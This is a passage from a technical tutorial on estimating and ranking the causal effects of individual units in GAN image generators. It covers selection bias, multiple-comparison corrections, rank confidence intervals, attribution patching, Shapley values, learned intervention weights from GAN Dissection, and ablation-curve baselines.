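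The best remedy is to estimate the chosen unit's effect again on fresh latent vectors. Much of the statistical literature is about avoiding this step, because a new clinical trial is expensive, but a generator can produce new scenes at will. Measuring the unit on another 5,000 latent vectors takes 10,000 generator runs, about 2% of the runs needed to test all 512 units on 1,000. The new estimate is free of selection bias as long as the researcher reports it regardless of its value. Dropping a unit with a disappointing estimate and trying the runner-up reintroduces selection.

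Fresh vectors are also better than holding back part of the original sample, since the full sample gives the best chance of choosing well. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections in simulated experiments and found none that was best for every purpose. Plain averages over all the data worked best for choosing an option. Cross-fitting chooses on one part of the data, estimates on the other, then swaps the parts. When the options were similar, it gave the least biased estimate of how good the chosen option was. When they differed widely, the plain average was again best, because the best option was nearly always chosen.

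Fresh vectors correct the estimate for a chosen unit, but a claim about all 512 units, such as how many affect paintings, needs a correction for multiple comparisons. With the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, about 26 of the 512 units would pass even if none had an effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to 3.9 standard errors, or 0.37 points. Unit A passes easily at 6.3, but a unit with an estimate of 0.30 would not.

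The Bonferroni correction is valid however the errors are correlated, but it can be stricter than necessary. Zrnic and Fithian's method produces a confidence interval for the winner, and candidates far behind it have little effect on the interval. If only ten units were close to the top, the margin would be near 2.8 standard errors instead of 3.9. The method also extends to the top few units. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops intervals and estimates that remain valid given which candidate won. These methods are most useful for published results that nobody can rerun.

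### How uncertain a rank is

Bootstrapping the ranking means resampling the latent vectors, ranking the units again, and reporting the range that each unit's rank covers. *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) shows that this can fail when some effects are nearly equal. Suppose two units have exactly equal effects, but chance has put one ahead by one standard error. The bootstrap carries that lead into the resamples and ranks the same unit first in about 84% of them. Smaller resamples reduce the problem. With 200 latent vectors drawn from the 1,000, the figure falls to 67%. But the result then depends on the size of the resample, which is hard to choose well.

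*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by working with differences. To find the possible ranks of unit A, the method computes a confidence interval for the difference between A's effect and that of each of the other 511 units. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95% probability, all 511 contain the true differences. The method then counts the units whose effects are clearly larger or clearly smaller than A's. If 2 are clearly larger and 480 are clearly smaller, A's rank lies between 3 and 512 − 480 = 32. The bootstrap can still estimate how wide the intervals must be, accounting for the correlation between units. The R package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) implements this method.

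The same approach can produce a list of every unit that could belong to the top 20. A unit leaves the list only if at least 20 others are clearly better. The list will often be long. With 1,000 latent vectors and a Bonferroni margin, two units like A and B must differ by about 0.31 points, half of A's effect, before one is clearly better. Mogstad and colleagues had the same problem when they ranked American regions by how far children from poor families rise in income. The ranks were fairly precise among the 50 most populous regions, but in the national ranking they often could not tell whether a region ranked high or low. Ranking a shortlist of units instead of the whole layer should likewise give more precise ranks, provided the researcher picks the shortlist using other images.

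Some rankings are still stable at the top. Hall and Miller (2010), in *Modeling the Variability of Rankings*, observe that a few leading institutions often keep their ranks even after extensive revisions of the data. A ranking of a generator's units could be similarly stable if a few units had much larger effects than the rest, and the intervals for the gaps between effects would show whether they do.

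A simpler check is to measure how much the selected set changes between resamples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for groups of connections selected in three language models. The number of connections shared by two selections, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, averaged only 0.56. They recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a selection stable. Two sets of 20 units would need to share 18 to reach that level. The bootstrap's poor handling of near-ties also affects this figure, so it is more useful as a warning sign than as a measure of confidence.

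### Rare classes

When an object is rare, most randomly chosen images contribute almost nothing to the estimate. If only one image in 100 from a bathroom generator has a painting, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten useful images, and the estimate depends heavily on those ten. The usual standard error is also unreliable, because nearly all the differences are zero and a few are large.

Stratified sampling solves this by splitting the images into those with and without a painting. The experimenter first generates, say, 20,000 untouched images and segments them, which should find about 200 with a painting. They then ablate the unit in these 200 and in 200 randomly chosen images from the rest, and weight each group by its true frequency:

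$$\hat d = W_1 \bar d_1 + W_0 \bar d_0 \qquad \mathrm{SE}^2 \approx \frac{W_1^2\sigma_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{W_0^2\sigma_0^2}{n_0}$$

Here $W_1$ is 0.01 and $W_0$ is 0.99. Suppose the ablation removes an average of 1 point of coverage in images with a painting (standard deviation 1.5) and has no average effect in the others (standard deviation 0.02). The overall effect is 0.010 points, with a standard error of 0.0019 after allowing for uncertainty in the 1% itself. Simple random sampling would need about 9,200 latent vectors to reach the same standard error. Testing all 512 units would take 4.7 million generator runs with simple random sampling but 225,000 with stratification, which reuses the same initial search for every unit.

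Without the weights, averaging the two equal-sized groups would give 0.5 points, fifty times the true effect. Bau and colleagues also oversampled relevant positions, but only while searching for units.

Some experimenters discard the images that lack the object, so they measure the average effect only over images that contain it. In the living room example, say 40% of the rooms have a painting, which covers 10% of the image on average. If unit A affects only those rooms, its average effect is 1.5 percentage points in them and 0.60 points over all rooms. Both figures are correct for the images they cover, and the relative effect is 15% in both cases.

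The two relative effects can also disagree. For example, an ablation might remove the painting from 50 of the 400 rooms that have one and add a painting of the same size to 50 of the other 600. The total painting area would not change, so the average effect would be zero, but an experimenter who looked only at the 400 rooms would report that the unit accounts for an eighth of all paintings. Selecting only images that had a painting before the ablation misses the paintings it adds to other rooms. It also favours images where the segmenter mistook something else for a painting, and any small change to the image may make that label disappear. Ablating random units in the same 400 rooms would give a baseline for how often these mistaken labels disappear.

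### Truncated latent vectors

Users of image generators often truncate the latent vectors, either by redrawing extreme values or by pulling every vector towards the average one. The images tend to look better but vary less. An effect measured on these images applies to the truncated generator, and may be larger or smaller than the effect under full sampling. For example, truncation makes unusual rooms rarer, so a unit that matters mainly in such rooms will seem less important.

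Reweighting cannot undo truncation because it cannot restore scenes that were never sampled. The sensible choice is the truncation that people will use with the generator. The same setting should be used for the untouched images, the altered images and the images used to compute $k$, and it should be reported with any published effect.

### The cost in generator runs

Testing 512 units one at a time on 1,000 latent vectors requires 512,000 ablated images plus 1,000 untouched ones, which all the units can share. The segmenter has to process all 513,000 images. At 50 images a second, the job would take almost three hours, or about 14 hours with the 4,900 latent vectors needed to separate A from B. Saving the feature maps at layer4 avoids rerunning the early layers, but this reduces the computation only slightly because those layers work on small grids.

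Testing all the units roughly and then concentrating on the best ones takes fewer runs. The experimenter could test all 512 units on 200 latent vectors, keep the top 50, and test those on 5,000 new vectors. This takes about 358,000 runs and lowers the standard error for the 50 units to 0.042 points. However, the first round could drop a good unit, because the standard error at that stage is 0.21 points. If the other units had no effect, A would reach the top 50 about 94% of the time, but a unit with half its effect would often be dropped. The final estimates should use only the second round, because the first-round results helped to select the 50 units.

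### Replacing ablations with gradients

A gradient can estimate the effects of all 512 units at once. Let $S$ be the segmenter's mean probability of "painting" over the image, since hard labels have no useful gradient. One backward pass through the segmenter and the later layers shows how $S$ responds to a tiny change in each value of the feature maps. Multiplying by the full change that ablation would make gives an estimate for unit $u$:

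$$\hat d_u = \sum_p r_{u,p}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial r_{u,p}}$$

where $p$ runs over the cells of the grid. If a backward pass costs as much as two forward ones, 1,000 latent vectors cost the equivalent of 3,000 runs instead of 513,000. Researchers who study language models call this attribution patching.

The method extrapolates the response to a tiny change in a straight line all the way to zero, so it fails badly when the outcome is saturated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an output $1-e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 0.993, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.034. The same could happen with a unit that makes a painting unmistakable. If the segmenter already gives the painting a probability near 1, weakening the unit slightly changes almost nothing, even though removing it would erase the painting. *AtP* (2024) reports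 many such underestimates in language models, where the softmax that divides attention between words saturates. A segmenter's final probabilities typically come from a softmax too.

Gradient estimates can also be too large. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), they were about twice the measured effects and explained only 27% of their variance. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared estimates with measured effects in five training runs of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, and found a negative correlation in three. The outcome was the training loss, which is almost flat once training has finished, so its gradient is mostly noise. This failure may not carry over to painting area, which is not a generator's training loss.

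Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in the layers after the altered component. This curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it, so inspecting a unit does not show whether its estimate is reliable. They correct the estimate with a second-order term, which takes one more backward pass. But each unit needs its own correction, and ablating a unit takes only one forward pass, so direct ablation takes less computation for a layer of 512 units. Averaging the gradient at several points between the unit's value and zero has the same drawback, because it recovers the true effect only if no other unit changes along the way.

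Gradients work better when combined with a few real ablations. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the error in a component's gradient estimate tends to recur from one input to the next. They measured this error on a few inputs and added the average to the gradient estimates for the rest. On a test of factual recall, this cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%. Using the same few measurements without gradients gave errors 6 to 15 times as large as those of the corrected estimates.

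For the painting units, the experimenter might compute gradients on 10,000 latent vectors and ablate every unit on a separate 200. Each unit's estimate is its mean gradient estimate over the 10,000 plus a correction, which is the measured effect minus the gradient estimate, averaged over the 200. If the measured effects and gradient estimates both use the segmenter's probabilities, the result is unbiased even when the gradients are poor, because the correction accounts for their average error. Suppose the gradient estimates have a standard deviation of 3 points and their errors a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is then 0.077 points, lower than with 1,000 plain ablations per unit, and the method takes the equivalent of about 133,000 runs, roughly a quarter of the computation. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error rises to 0.21, no better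 than with the 200 ablations alone.

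## Ranking units and choosing a set

Ablating units one at a time measures how much of an object disappears when only that unit is turned off. Units can be ranked by this amount, but the top 20 may not be the best 20 to ablate together. Later layers combine many units at every position, so the effect of one unit can depend on whether another is on. Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they searched for a set of units with a large joint effect.

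### Where one-at-a-time ranking fails

Suppose three units, A, B and C, affect lamps in each of two hypothetical living-room generators. In the redundant generator, A and B carry the same signal, and either one is enough for the later layers to draw 95% of the normal lamp area. In the conjunctive generator, the later layers draw that 95% only if A and B are both on. C accounts for the other 5% in both generators.

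| Units ablated | Lamp area removed, redundant generator | Lamp area removed, conjunctive generator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 95% |
| B | 0% | 95% |
| C | 5% | 5% |
| A and B | 95% | 95% |
| A and C | 5% | 100% |
| A, B and C | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of the three single effects | 5% | 195% |

In the redundant generator, A and B each supply the signal when the other is ablated, so ablating either one alone changes nothing. Unit C therefore ranks first with an effect of 5%, although ablating A and B together removes 19 times as much. A larger sample would not change this ranking, because the true effect of ablating A or B alone is zero. Trained networks also contain such backups, for example among the GPT-2-small heads studied in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Redundancy may be one reason why ablation shrinks chairs in conference rooms but rarely eliminates them.

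In the conjunctive generator, A and B both rank above C, which is reasonable. But the effects of A and B count the same 95% of lamps, so the single-unit effects add up to almost twice the number of lamps that exist. Someone who picks the top two units gets A and B, and ablating the second removes no more lamps, whereas ablating A and C would remove every lamp.

Subtracting the two single effects from the effect of ablating the pair shows which case applies. For A and B, the result is 95 − 0 − 0 = +95 points in the redundant generator and 95 − 95 − 95 = −95 points in the conjunctive one. But a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and testing them all on 1,000 latent vectors would take about 131 million generator runs, or a month at 50 images a second. These tests would still miss the redundancy when an object has three interchangeable sources.

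Insertion has the opposite problem, because it misses units that only work together. Suppose A and B are both off in a cell without a lamp. In the redundant generator, switching on either unit alone draws a lamp, so each gets full credit. In the conjunctive generator, switching on one unit alone has no effect, so neither gets any. A ranking by the full average causal effect, which adds the effects of insertion and removal, would give A and B some credit in both generators.

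Even ranking units by their single-unit effects can fail. Suppose a lamp appears whenever at least two of three units are on. Ablating one unit when all three are on does not remove the lamp, and turning one on where all three are off does not produce one. Each unit therefore has a single-unit effect of zero, although together the three completely control whether the lamp appears.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

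Game theorists have a standard way to divide a joint result among players who depend on one another, the Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the units of image classifiers. Let $N$ be the units under study and $v(S)$ the amount of the object when the units in $S$ keep their normal values and the rest of $N$ are off. The Shapley value of unit $u$ is

$$\phi_u = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{u\}} \frac{v(S\cup\{u\}) - v(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

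An equivalent procedure is to ablate the units one after another, credit each with the lamp area that disappears when it is ablated, and average each unit's credit over all possible orders.

Three units can be removed in six orders, and A comes before B in half of them. In the redundant generator, the lamps disappear only once both A and B are removed, so A gets 95 points when it comes after B and 0 when it comes before. In the conjunctive generator, the lamps disappear as soon as either is removed, so A gets 95 points only when it comes before B. A and B each average 47.5 points in both generators. C always gets 5, and the three values add up to 100.

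Ghorbani and Zou chose the Shapley value because it is the only way to divide the total among units that has three further properties. A unit that never changes the result gets zero. Two units that are interchangeable in every combination get equal values. If the outcome is a sum of several outcomes, a unit's value is the sum of its values for each. For a generator, this last property lets an experimenter compute the values separately for each latent vector and average them.

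The Shapley values are the same in the two generators, but removing 95% of the lamps requires ablating two units in the redundant generator and only one in the conjunctive generator. A high Shapley value therefore shows that a unit matters in some combinations, but not which ones. Shapley values can also undervalue units with many substitutes. If ten units can each supply 60% of an object's area on their own, each has a Shapley value of 6 points, and an unrelated unit with a lone effect of 8 points outranks all ten.

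The exact calculation requires testing every combination of units, and 512 units have 2⁵¹² of them. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate the values by turning units off in random orders, with two shortcuts. The first is to stop going through an order once the network's performance falls below a set threshold, and count the remaining units' contributions as zero. The second is to stop sampling a unit once its confidence interval no longer contains the 100th-largest estimate, because it is then clear whether the unit belongs among the top 100. On a face classifier with 2,976 units, plain sampling took around 100,000 samples per unit, and the second shortcut brought this below 10,000 for most units. The values with and without the second shortcut had a rank correlation of 0.988. The first shortcut reduced the computation by nearly another factor of ten.

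In Inception-v3, a classifier with 17,216 units, fixing the 10 units with the highest Shapley values at their mean outputs lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and fixing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Doing the same to 20 random units made no difference. The ranking clearly found units that matter, but a comparison with random units cannot show whether ablating units one at a time would have found an equally good set.

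Turning units off in a random order causes a particular problem in image generators, because on average half of the other units are already off when a unit's turn comes. With 256 of 512 units off, a generator is unlikely to draw anything like a living room, and the segmenter's labels for such an image mean little. Stopping early avoids some of these images, but much of the average would still come from a badly damaged generator.

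A shortlist mostly solves this. The experimenter picks ten candidate units, leaves the other 502 untouched and computes exact Shapley values over the ten. With 1,024 combinations and 1,000 latent vectors, this takes about a million runs, twice as many as ablating every unit in the layer one at a time. The ten values add up to the effect of removing all ten units together. The weak point is the choice of shortlist, because one based on single ablations would leave out A and B in the redundant generator. A shortlist based on IoU scores would probably include them, since units that carry the same lamp signal should both match lamps.

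### Greedy selection

A greedy search builds a set one unit at a time, starting with the unit whose ablation has the largest effect. It then tests each remaining unit with the chosen units already ablated, adds the one that increases the effect most, and repeats until the set is large enough.

In the conjunctive generator, the search selects A or B first. The other then adds nothing, so the search selects C second, and these two units are enough to remove all the lamps. Ranking units one at a time or by Shapley value would have selected A and B.

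In the redundant generator, greedy selection picks C first. A and B each still add nothing, so it then picks between them by chance. In a real layer, it would first pick every unit with an effect of 0.1%, and these could fill all 20 places before it reached A or B. Greedy selection accounts for the units already in the set, but it cannot detect that two units would work well together if neither has an effect alone.

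Running the search backwards fixes this in both generators. It starts with all the candidates off and restores the unit that brings back the least of the object. In the redundant generator, restoring A or B brings back 95% and restoring C only 5%, so C goes back first and the pair stays off. In the conjunctive generator, restoring A brings back nothing while B is off, so the search restores one of the pair and keeps the other off along with C. However, with 512 units off there is no usable image to start from, so the backward search also needs a shortlist.

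| Search, with 1,000 latent vectors | Sets tested | Generator runs | Time at 50 images a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 512 units alone | 512 | 0.5 million | 3 hours |
| Greedy, up to 20 of 512 units | 10,050 | 10 million | 56 hours |
| Backward, from 40 candidates to 20 | 610 | 0.6 million | 3.4 hours |

The winner's curse applies at every greedy step, so the final set needs a new measurement on fresh latent vectors.

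### Learning the whole intervention at once

There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to test one by one. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues therefore replaced the choice to include or exclude each unit with a degree of intervention. The vector $\alpha$ has one entry per unit, each between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the unit unchanged and 1 overwrites it completely. Because the entries vary continuously, they could use gradients to improve all 512 at the same time.

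Write $r_P$ for the values of all the units at the chosen positions $P$, and $r_{\overline{P}}$ for the values everywhere else. The partly ablated and partly inserted images are

$$x'_a = f\big((1-\alpha)\odot r_P,\ r_{\overline{P}}\big) \qquad x'_i = f\big(\alpha\odot k + (1-\alpha)\odot r_P,\ r_{\overline{P}}\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each unit's value by its own entry in the vector, and $k$ contains the "on" values from earlier. Take a unit with the value 4 and an "on" value of 6. With $\alpha_u = 0.25$, partial ablation lowers it to 3 and partial insertion raises it to 4.5. With $\alpha_u = 1$, the results are 0 and 6, the same as in ordinary ablation and insertion. Härkönen (2019), in a modified copy of the code, describes both edits with one rule: the new value is the replacement times $\alpha$ plus the old value times $1-\alpha$. For ablation the replacement is zero.

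The quantity to maximise, $\delta_{\alpha\to c}$, is the average causal effect computed from these two images. If every entry is 0 or 1, this is exactly the average causal effect of the units whose entry is 1. But maximising it alone would select nearly everything, because overwriting all the units at a position is a very strong way to produce or destroy the object. Bau and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the size of $\alpha$:

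$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha\big(-\delta_{\alpha\to c} + \lambda\|\alpha\|_2\big)$$

Here $\|\alpha\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method penalizes intervening. After each gradient step, the method clamps $\alpha$ by setting any entry below 0 to 0 and any entry above 1 to 1.

### The starting point

The search starts from the IoU scores, scaled so that the best-matching unit has an entry of 1:

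$$\alpha_u = \frac{\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}}{\max_v \mathrm{IoU}_{v,c}}$$

Three units with IoU scores of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.02 would start at 1, 0.75 and 0.10. The matching step already provides these scores, so the starting values require no new measurements.

Starting from $\alpha = 0$ would be worse, for the same reason that single ablations fail. At that point, the gradient of the ablation half is the attribution-patching estimate of the effect of removing each unit while all the others work normally.

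As a simple model of the redundant generator, suppose the share of the lamp that disappears is $\alpha_A\alpha_B$, so that the lamp weakens only if both units do. The gradient is then $\alpha_B$ for A and $\alpha_A$ for B. If both start at zero, both gradients are zero and the ablation half never selects either unit. If A starts at 1 and B at 0.75, the gradients are 0.75 and 1, which keep A at its maximum and raise B to the same level. Even if B started at zero, A's high entry would still raise it. The joint search can find a redundant pair that one-at-a-time ablation misses, provided at least one member matches the object well.

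### Where to intervene during the search

Each step of the search intervenes at single cells of the grid. Most cells in a church generator contain no door and cannot be made to show one, so the gradient there is close to zero.

Bau and colleagues therefore chose cells where the object could be either removed or inserted. Half of the cells contain the object, so ablation can remove it. The other half do not contain it but would if all the units there were set to $k$, so setting a subset of the units might also produce it. Testing all the units first confirms that insertion is possible at a cell before the search for the units it requires.

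With this sampling, the search maximises a score that differs from the average causal effect over random positions. Suppose doors cover 2% of cells and an insertion can succeed in another 10%. In an average over uniformly chosen cells, removal could contribute at most 2 percentage points and insertion up to 10. With equal numbers of each kind of cell, removal and insertion count equally, so removal gets more weight than it would in the formula. This is probably an improvement for deleting objects, since insertion would otherwise dominate for any rare class.

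The search also ablates units in one cell at a time, whereas the evaluation in *GAN Dissection* ablates them across the whole image. A unit that matters mainly when it is ablated everywhere would therefore have too low an entry in $\alpha$. An experimenter who only wants to remove objects can ablate units across the whole image during the search too, and drop the insertion half.

### Settings in the released code

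The written description leaves several settings open. The official repository, hosted by CSAILVision on GitHub, lists an open request from October 2020 for more detail on how to obtain $\alpha$. Public copies of the released code have these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Images searched for cells with the object | 10,000 |
| Cells used for training | 1,000 of each kind |
| Cells used for evaluation | 200 of each kind |
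| Passes through the training cells | 10 |
| Optimiser | Adam, with a learning rate of 0.01 |
| Penalty | 0.005 times the sum of the squared entries |

To find cells with the object, the code segments 10,000 images, takes the cell the object covers most in each, and keeps the 1,200 images with the best coverage. It also gets $k$ from these 10,000 images. To find cells for insertion, it takes another 10,000 latent vectors and tries five cells for each, favouring places where the object often appears. At each cell it sets all the units to $k$ and records how much the object's area grows. It discards cells that already contained the object and again keeps the best 1,200.

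Both groups are therefore extreme cases rather than a random sample. The search uses doors that fill a cell and places where a door is easiest to add. These cases give strong gradients, but the search may miss units that matter for small or distant doors. The 200 evaluation cells come from the same groups, so a good evaluation score does not show that the set works on ordinary images.

Rare objects cause a different problem. If 1 image in 100 contains a painting, only about 100 of the 10,000 images have one. The code still keeps 1,200 images, so more than nine tenths of the cells for the ablation half contain nothing to ablate. For such a class, the experimenter should train on fewer cells or search many more images, about 120,000 to find 1,200 that contain a painting.

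The code updates $\alpha$ after every 20 cells of each kind, for 50 updates per pass and 500 in all. Adam scales each entry's step by the recent size of its gradient, so an entry with a consistent gradient moves by about 0.01 per update and can cross the whole range from 0 to 1 in roughly 100 updates. Units with a clear effect therefore get more than enough updates to leave their starting value, but units with weak or noisy gradients may still be near it at the end.

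Finding the cells takes about 70,000 generator runs, and training takes the equivalent of another 60,000 if a backward pass needs as much compute as two forward passes. Together they take about a quarter of the compute needed to ablate all 512 units one at a time on 1,000 latent vectors.

### From weights to a set of 20

After the search, Bau and colleagues rank the units by their entries in $\alpha^*$, keep the 20 highest and set the rest to zero. They use 20 for every class and model so that comparisons are fair. They don't estimate how many units an object depends on, which could be 5 for one class and 60 for another.

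Bau and colleagues added the penalty to get a minimal set of units, but a penalty on squares tends to spread weight across units, so the selection depends more on the cut than one might expect. Suppose two units carry the same signal and a total weight of 1 is enough for the full effect. If one unit has all the weight, the penalty is 1² = 1 times the penalty rate. If the weight is split equally, it is only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 times the rate. The version with the square root is also lower for the equal split, at 0.71 against 1. The pressure that the squared penalty puts on a weight also fades as the weight approaches zero, so many units can keep small weights. A penalty on the plain sum of the weights would be the same for both splits and would push the weights of weak units to zero.

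If the weight in $\alpha$ is spread thinly over 50 similar units, keeping only the top 20 discards much of the intervention that the search found to work. The effect of those 20 units must be measured separately because it can differ from the effect of the full $\alpha$.

The measured effect also depends on whether the 20 units keep their fractional weights. Bau and colleagues describe keeping the top entries of $\alpha$ and setting the others to zero. If that description is taken literally, a unit with an entry of 0.6 would keep 40% of its activation during ablation. Forcing all 20 units fully to zero is a stronger intervention, and the released code has options for evaluating both. Anyone who reports the effect of a learned set should state which they used.

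### What a learned weight means

Each entry in $\alpha^*$ is the intervention strength that a search found for one unit, given the strengths for the other 511. It is not the unit's own average causal effect, so an entry of 0.8 does not mean that a unit has twice the effect of a unit with 0.4.

A unit's weight depends on the penalty. If forcing the unit fully adds a constant gain $g$ to the objective, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the square of the weight, the best weight is $g/(2\lambda)$, up to the maximum of 1. The table applies this formula to three units, with the gain in percentage points of a cell's area.

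| Gain from the unit | Entry with λ = 0.005 | Entry with λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 point | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 points | 0.40 | 0.10 |

With the code's default penalty of $\lambda = 0.005$, a unit that adds 1 point gets the same entry as one that adds 3, because both reach the maximum of 1. If 40 units reach it, the top 20 are an arbitrary half of them. A larger penalty separates the units, but one that is too large would leave every entry near zero. Counting the entries at exactly 1 quickly shows whether the top of the ranking is meaningful. The published formula applies $\lambda$ to the square root of the sum, while the code applies it to the sum itself, so a value that suits one does not carry over to the other.

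Some units with low weights matter as much as those with high weights. In the earlier example, a lamp appears whenever any two of three units are on. Once the entries for two of the units have reached 1, overwriting the third adds nothing to removal or insertion, so the penalty pushes its entry towards zero. The third unit still has the same role in the generator as the other two, and a different starting point could have given it a high weight instead of one of them.

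A unit can even get a high weight for an object it suppresses. Suppose a unit that suppresses doors has a value of 5 on bare walls and 1 where there is a door. Its "on" value for doors is therefore 1. Inserting it on a bare wall lowers it from 5 to 1, which helps a door to appear, so the insertion half of the objective raises the unit's weight. In a cell with a door, ablation lowers it only from 1 to 0, so the ablation half does little to reduce that weight. The unit could reach the top 20 for doors, and ablating it across the whole image would lower it from 5 to 0 on every bare wall, which might add doors. Checking whether each selected unit is more active where the object is present would catch this.

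Two runs can both succeed and still produce different sets, because some units may be interchangeable. If that is the only reason the sets differ, they should have similar joint effects on the same fresh latent vectors, and either can be used to edit images. It is harder to show that these particular 20 units are *the* door units, because the same units would have to be selected again when the experimenter changes the starting point, the penalty and the training images.

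The experimenter can also test each unit in a final set of 20 by restoring it while the other 19 stay off. With 1,000 latent vectors, this takes 20,000 runs. If restoring a unit brings back none of the object, the set does not need that unit, and the experimenter can drop it and test the remaining 19 again. They should drop only one unit at a time, because restoring either of two units alone may bring back none of the object even though restoring both does.

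## Testing a ranking by removing and inserting objects

If a ranking of units for an object is good, ablating the first few should remove much of the object, and lower-ranked units should matter less. An experimenter can test this by ablating units in ranked order and measuring how much of the object remains. Switching the top units on where the object is absent tests whether they can also produce it.

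### The ablation curve

Let $x_{a,m}$ be the image with the top $m$ units at zero in every position. The ablation curve is the average area of the class in these images, as a share of its normal area:

$$C(m) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z[s_c(x_{a,m})]}{\mathbb{E}_z[s_c(x)]}$$

The curve starts at 100% and falls steeply if the ranking is good. The table gives three invented curves for chandeliers in a dining-room generator with 512 units in the layer.

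| Units ablated | Chandelier area left, causal ranking | IoU ranking | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 62% | 98% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 96% |
| 40 | 20% | 24% | 91% |

Turning off about 8 units from the top of the causal ranking halves the chandelier area, while the IoU ranking requires about 17. At 40 units the two rankings are nearly level. Every ranking gives the same result once all 512 units are off, so small sets are the most informative. The mean height of each curve over the first 20 units summarizes the comparison, and it is 49% for the causal ranking and 67% for the IoU ranking. Curves can cross, so the experimenter should choose that range before looking at them.

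The drop at each step depends on which units were already ablated, so it does not measure the effect of the newly added unit alone. In the redundant generator described earlier, either unit A or unit B can supply the signal for 95% of the lamp area. If A is ranked first and B second, the curve stays at 100% after A is ablated and falls to 5% after B is ablated too, because neither unit is left to supply the signal.

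If the curve levels off well above zero, ablating the next units on the list removes no more of the object, and the object has some other source. If the curve rises, ablating those units adds more of the object, which can happen when the units normally suppress it.

### What to compare the curve with

A steep curve is weak evidence by itself, because ablating any 20 units might damage the object. Ablating random sets of the same size shows how much loss to expect from ablation in general. This baseline may be above zero, because a random set can include units that match the object. In the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units at layer4 match sofas, so a random set of 20 contains two or three of them on average. Several random sets are better than one, since a single set may be unusual. If the ranking were no better than chance, the chosen set would remove more of the object than every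 one of 20 random sets with probability 1 in 21.

Random units may also have smaller values than the chosen ones, and setting smaller values to zero disturbs the layer less. Drawing the random units from those whose values have a similar average size removes this difference.

*GAN Dissection* includes a random baseline for units that cause visual artefacts. Ablating 20 random units barely changed the image-quality score, from 43.16 to 43.17. The paper's tree curve compares two rankings with each other but not with random sets of units.

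The second comparison is with an IoU ranking, which takes one pass over perhaps 1,000 images to compute. The learned search for a causal ranking takes the equivalent of about 130,000 generator runs. This extra computation is not justified if the causal ranking removes no more of the object than the IoU ranking does.

Every curve should also be measured on images that weren't used to compute the ranking. Otherwise, the winner's curse will bias the comparison toward whichever ranking used them. These should be ordinary images, not the released code's evaluation cells.

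In their 2020 article, Bau and colleagues followed this design for a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training images, then measured the effect of removing whole sets on held-out images. The network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. Removing the top 4 units lowered this to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%; guessing would give 50%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

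They also ran the opposite test and removed the 492 lowest-ranked units. Accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, so the top 20 were nearly enough for that task. Across all the classes, removing the top 20 reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. Ranking units one at a time therefore worked well here, despite the problems that redundancy can cause.

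The opposite test, which leaves on only 20 of a layer's 512 units, does not work for a generator because it is unlikely to draw a recognisable scene with the other 492 off. Insertion is the nearest equivalent, since it tests whether a few units are enough to produce the object while the rest of the layer works normally.

### Trees in church scenes

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues compared two rankings of the units in a Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches: a causal ranking by the learned weights $\alpha^*$ and a ranking by IoU with trees. They ablated larger and larger sets of units from each ranking, using the same units for every image. In the example images, with 0, 5, 10 and 20 units ablated, the trees thin out while the buildings stay. They plotted the effect of removal instead of the tree area left, so a better ranking gives a higher curve. They reported a stronger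 effect from the ranking by learned weights.

This is the most direct evidence that the search is worth running, but it covers only one class in one generator. The search also starts from the IoU scores, so the two lists probably share many units. The gap between the curves therefore measures only how much the search improved on its starting point.

A more revealing comparison would separate the shared units from the rest. Suppose the two top-20 lists share 12 units, and ablating those 12 removes 45% of the trees. Also ablating the 8 units found only by the search raises this to 60%, while ablating the 8 found only by IoU instead raises it to 53%. The rankings look similar when only these totals are compared, but the search's 8 units add 15 points, nearly twice the 8 points added by IoU's.

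### How far IoU gets without a causal search

In their 2020 article, Bau and colleagues used IoU alone to choose units. Switching off the 20 units chosen for trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels in church scenes. Buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Their painting tool, which lets a user add or erase objects with a brush, also uses the 20 units with the highest IoU for each object.

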